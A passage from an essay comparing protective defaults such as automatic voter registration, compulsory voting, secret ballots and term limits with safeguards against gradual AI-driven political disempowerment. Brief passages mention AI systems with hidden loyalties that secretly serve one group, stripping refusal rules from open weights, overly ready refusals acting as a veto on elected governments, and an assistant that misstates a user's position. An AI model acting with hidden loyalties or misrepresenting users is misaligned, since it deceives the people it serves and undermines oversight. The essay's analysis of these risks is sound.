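The second, more serious problem is that political disempowerment is harder to measure than injury. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation, and how much elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. These measures would be useful but ambiguous. Labor's share of income could fall because people choose to work less, and laws were complicated long before AI. Researchers could correct the airbag forecasts by counting deaths, but a government that overestimated a safeguard against disempowerment might never find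 out.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from wage taxes and $20 billion from five AI companies of equal size. Twenty years later its revenue has doubled, but wage taxes bring in only $40 billion and the AI companies pay $160 billion.

| | At first | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue from wages** | $80 billion | $40 billion |
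| **Revenue from AI companies** | $20 billion | $160 billion |
| **Revenue lost while a quarter of workers strike** | 20% | 5% |
| **Revenue lost if one AI company leaves** | 4% | 16% |

In this example, a large strike at first hurts the state five times as much as a company's departure, but twenty years later the departure hurts it three times as much as the strike. The example leaves out the profits companies lose during a strike, but those losses would also shrink as AI took over the work.

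Even if every citizen of this state had an assistant that never flattered, taught patiently and left important decisions to its user, the numbers in the table would be the same. A group's political power depends on what it can give or withhold, so protecting each member's judgment does not protect the group's bargaining position.

The state could share its new wealth, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem from the economy to politics. People who depend on state payments have lost their economic leverage over the state, which has gained leverage over them.

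Alaska is a small example. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Voters still had some power, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full payment.

Protecting individuals can still help indirectly, because people who understand their situation can organize better. Sharma and colleagues, who include two of Kulveit's co-authors, describe another connection. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win business while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, important work will drift away from what people want. In their example, a person cares about a forest but lacks the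 time to write to the authorities about a plan to clear it, so an assistant writes the comment and gets the person's position wrong. A default that made the assistant check with the person first would help that person and give the authorities a more accurate picture of what the public wants.

### Automatic registration and compulsory voting

A car can protect a sleeping passenger, but political agency consists largely of acting, whether by arguing, organizing, voting or refusing to cooperate. Built-in protection can remove obstacles to these actions, but it can't perform them for people. Voting policy offers a way to test how much that matters, because some governments have made voting easier by default and others have made it a legal duty.

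Under automatic voter registration, a state adds eligible people to the rolls when they deal with an agency such as the motor vehicle office, unless they decline. Oregon was the first state to start, in January 2016. It mails people a card and gives them 21 days to opt out. The Center for American Progress' *Who Votes With Automatic Voter Registration?* (2017) reports that the state registered 272,702 people this way in 2016 and that more than 98,000 of them, about 36 percent, voted. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Oregon's First Test of Automatic Voter Registration Has Mixed Results* (2016) puts turnout at nearly 43 percent, which implies a smaller count of registrants. Among people who had registered by mail or online, 79 percent voted.

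Some of these people would have registered and voted anyway. In *Happy birthday*, Seljan and Gronke (2023) used the fact that driver's licenses in Oregon and California expire on birthdays. People with birthdays just before the cutoff for an election are more likely to register in time than people with birthdays just after it, and the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Seljan and Gronke estimated that, among new registrants added to the rolls because of an office visit, 29 percent voted in Oregon in 2016 and 38 percent voted in California in 2018.

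Between May and October 2016, Oregon automatically registered 88,737 new people. Nearly half would probably have registered anyway, mostly because staff at the motor vehicle office already had to ask visitors about it. Of the remaining 45,790, about a quarter voted, adding roughly 11,800 voters, or 0.39 percent of everyone eligible. This estimate covers only six months, and Oregonians renew their licenses every eight years, so the effect should grow.

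Comparisons across states suggest somewhat larger gains. *The Registration and Turnout Effects of Automatic Voter Registration* (McGhee, Hill and Romero, 2021) also found that the new registrants vote less than others, but that enough of them vote to raise turnout. *Automatic Voter Registration Report* (Fordham, 2022) gives McGhee, Hill and Romero's estimates as increases of 3 percent in registration and 1.3 percent in turnout. For systems like Oregon's, in which people opt out by mail, the estimates are 8.1 and 3.3 percent.

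Registration is no longer the main obstacle to voting in Oregon. According to the Oregon Secretary of State, 94.0 percent of eligible people were registered in November 2024, and 75.4 percent of those voted. That means about 71 percent of eligible people voted, 23 percent were registered but didn't vote, and 6 percent weren't registered. If the state registered the remaining 6 percent and 29 percent of them voted, turnout would rise by less than two percentage points.

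Automatic registration seems to do more for people who already want to vote. Kim (2022) found that a program in Orange County, California, raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points by automatically updating the registrations of voters who had moved. These people had chosen to register before, so an outdated address was probably the main thing keeping them from voting.

Compulsory voting has a much larger effect. Turnout in Australia's federal elections fell from more than 71 percent in 1919 to less than 60 percent in 1922, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Compulsory voting in Australia*. Parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, and turnout at the next election was over 91 percent. Fowler (2013) compared Australian states that adopted the rule at different times in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, and estimated that it raised turnout by 24 percentage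 points.

Australia's federal penalty for not voting is only A$20, yet about 90 percent of enrolled people voted in 2025. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Participation in the 2025 federal election* reports that 98.2 percent of eligible people were enrolled and that about 5.5 percent of lower-house ballots were invalid, so roughly 84 percent of eligible people cast a valid vote. As with seat belts, a legal duty to act has achieved more than a default that requires no action.

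More voting doesn't always give people more influence. Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer (2024), in *Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies*, argue that turnout matters because it affects policy and gives a government legitimacy. The evidence on policy is mixed, but Fowler found that compulsory voting raised the Australian Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 percentage points and increased pension spending. *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* found that it raised support for left-wing positions in Swiss referendums by up to 20 percentage points.

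Hoffman, León and Lombardi found a different result in Austria, where weakly enforced fines for not voting raised turnout by about 10 percentage points without changing government spending or election results. The fines mainly brought in people who had no party, little interest in politics and little information about it, so a law can raise turnout without giving people views they want to express by voting.

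AI could provide something closer to a passive vote. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving competitors. If such delegates voted for everyone, turnout would be 100 percent, but whoever controlled the delegates might control the election. People already delegate much of politics to legislators and unions, so delegation doesn't by itself take away their agency. They lose it when they can't tell what the delegate is doing or can't replace it, and preventing either requires citizens to pay attention.

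### When the regulators are losing power too

AI companies have reason to oppose rules that would cut into their profits, just as carmakers fought automatic crash protection. Governments may have a different reason to oppose such rules. A leader who wants to stay in power illegally would want an army that never refuses orders, but that leader's government would have to pass the law requiring soldiers to be human.

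The carmakers eventually lost because Congress and the courts had authority over them, and car crashes didn't make the companies richer or the regulators weaker. Replacing workers with AI could do both. AI companies would have more money for lobbying, and a government that depended on their taxes would have more to lose by offending them.

Giving the government more power to regulate carries its own danger. If people ask the state to control AI-made media because they worry it will manipulate them, the state gains power over what they read and watch. A country that restricts AI on its own may also fall behind competitors that don't. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

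The obvious response to political disempowerment is to act while the institutions still work. Governments today depend heavily on wages and human officials, so they can still pass rules that a weakened government could not. One part of a state can also restrain another.

In the Netherlands, a court and the data protection agency were independent enough to act against the government, but they acted too late to spare the families it had harmed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes how officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Many went deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. In 2020 the agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system in these cases, and a court in The Hague struck down the law behind another fraud detection system.

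### Secret ballots, constitutions and AI that refuses

Some political protections work much as Haddon wanted. The secret ballot protects voters from bosses and landlords without requiring the voters to be brave. Voters can't give up this protection in a polling booth because they have no way to prove how they voted, which also makes votes hard to buy.

Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) found that before the reform, right-wing parties, which the landowners favored, did much better in places where many farmworkers depended on a landlord, and that this advantage disappeared afterward. The secret ballot protected the workers' votes from economic pressure even though they remained as poor and as dependent as before. This is an encouraging precedent for a time when most people may have little economic power.

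The secret ballot still depends on people voting, officials counting honestly, and the design of the voting system. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), 99.3 percent of Oregon's voters cast their ballots by mail in 2024. Voting by mail is convenient, but it lets a domineering relative watch someone fill in a ballot at home.

Constitutional limits also protect people who never think about them, but only while somebody is willing to enforce them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) found that about a third of the presidents who had reached the end of their allowed time in office since 2000 tried to stay longer. The attempts that failed usually did so because of widespread public resistance, and courts did little to stop them. A term limit is therefore more like a seat belt than an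 airbag, because it works only if people use it. Automated police that could break up any protest would weaken term limits even if the constitution stayed the same.

AI systems could provide a newer protection by refusing to help anyone seize power illegally. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it is concerned that replacing those people with AI would remove this check, and it wants Claude's refusal to play a similar role. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls for rules against such help and for audits to find AI systems with hidden loyalties, which secretly serve one person or group.

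A rule that AI systems refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power is passive protection for citizens against a fairly specific event. But a government could train its own system without the rule, or remove it from a model with downloadable weights. Somebody also has to define an illegal seizure of power, and if an AI system refuses too readily, the company that trained it gains a veto over an elected government. The rule would also do little about gradual disempowerment, in which each step may be legal and even popular, such as when a state's revenue shifts from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies.

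### Design first or institutions first

Sharma and colleagues want developers to build assistants that support people's autonomy, which is close to Haddon's position. A few companies can change their assistants before legislators agree on a definition of disempowerment.

Dobbe starts from institutions and argues that technical choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe. One example is software that predicts crime. Its developers may remove a measured bias from its predictions, but if the police already patrol some neighborhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there. The developers may then train the next version on data from those arrests. A better model can't correct this unless the police also change how they work.

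Kulveit and colleagues agree that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough. They also admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They think even direct democracy might not help, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture.

The institutional view is more convincing about people's slow loss of bargaining power, because that can happen even when AI assistants behave well. Its supporters have yet to show which institutions would remain effective once governments no longer need most people's work. Developers can take more concrete steps against a sudden seizure of power, because they can train a system to refuse to help and let outsiders test whether it refuses. But it would still take a law to stop a government from buying another system that obeys.
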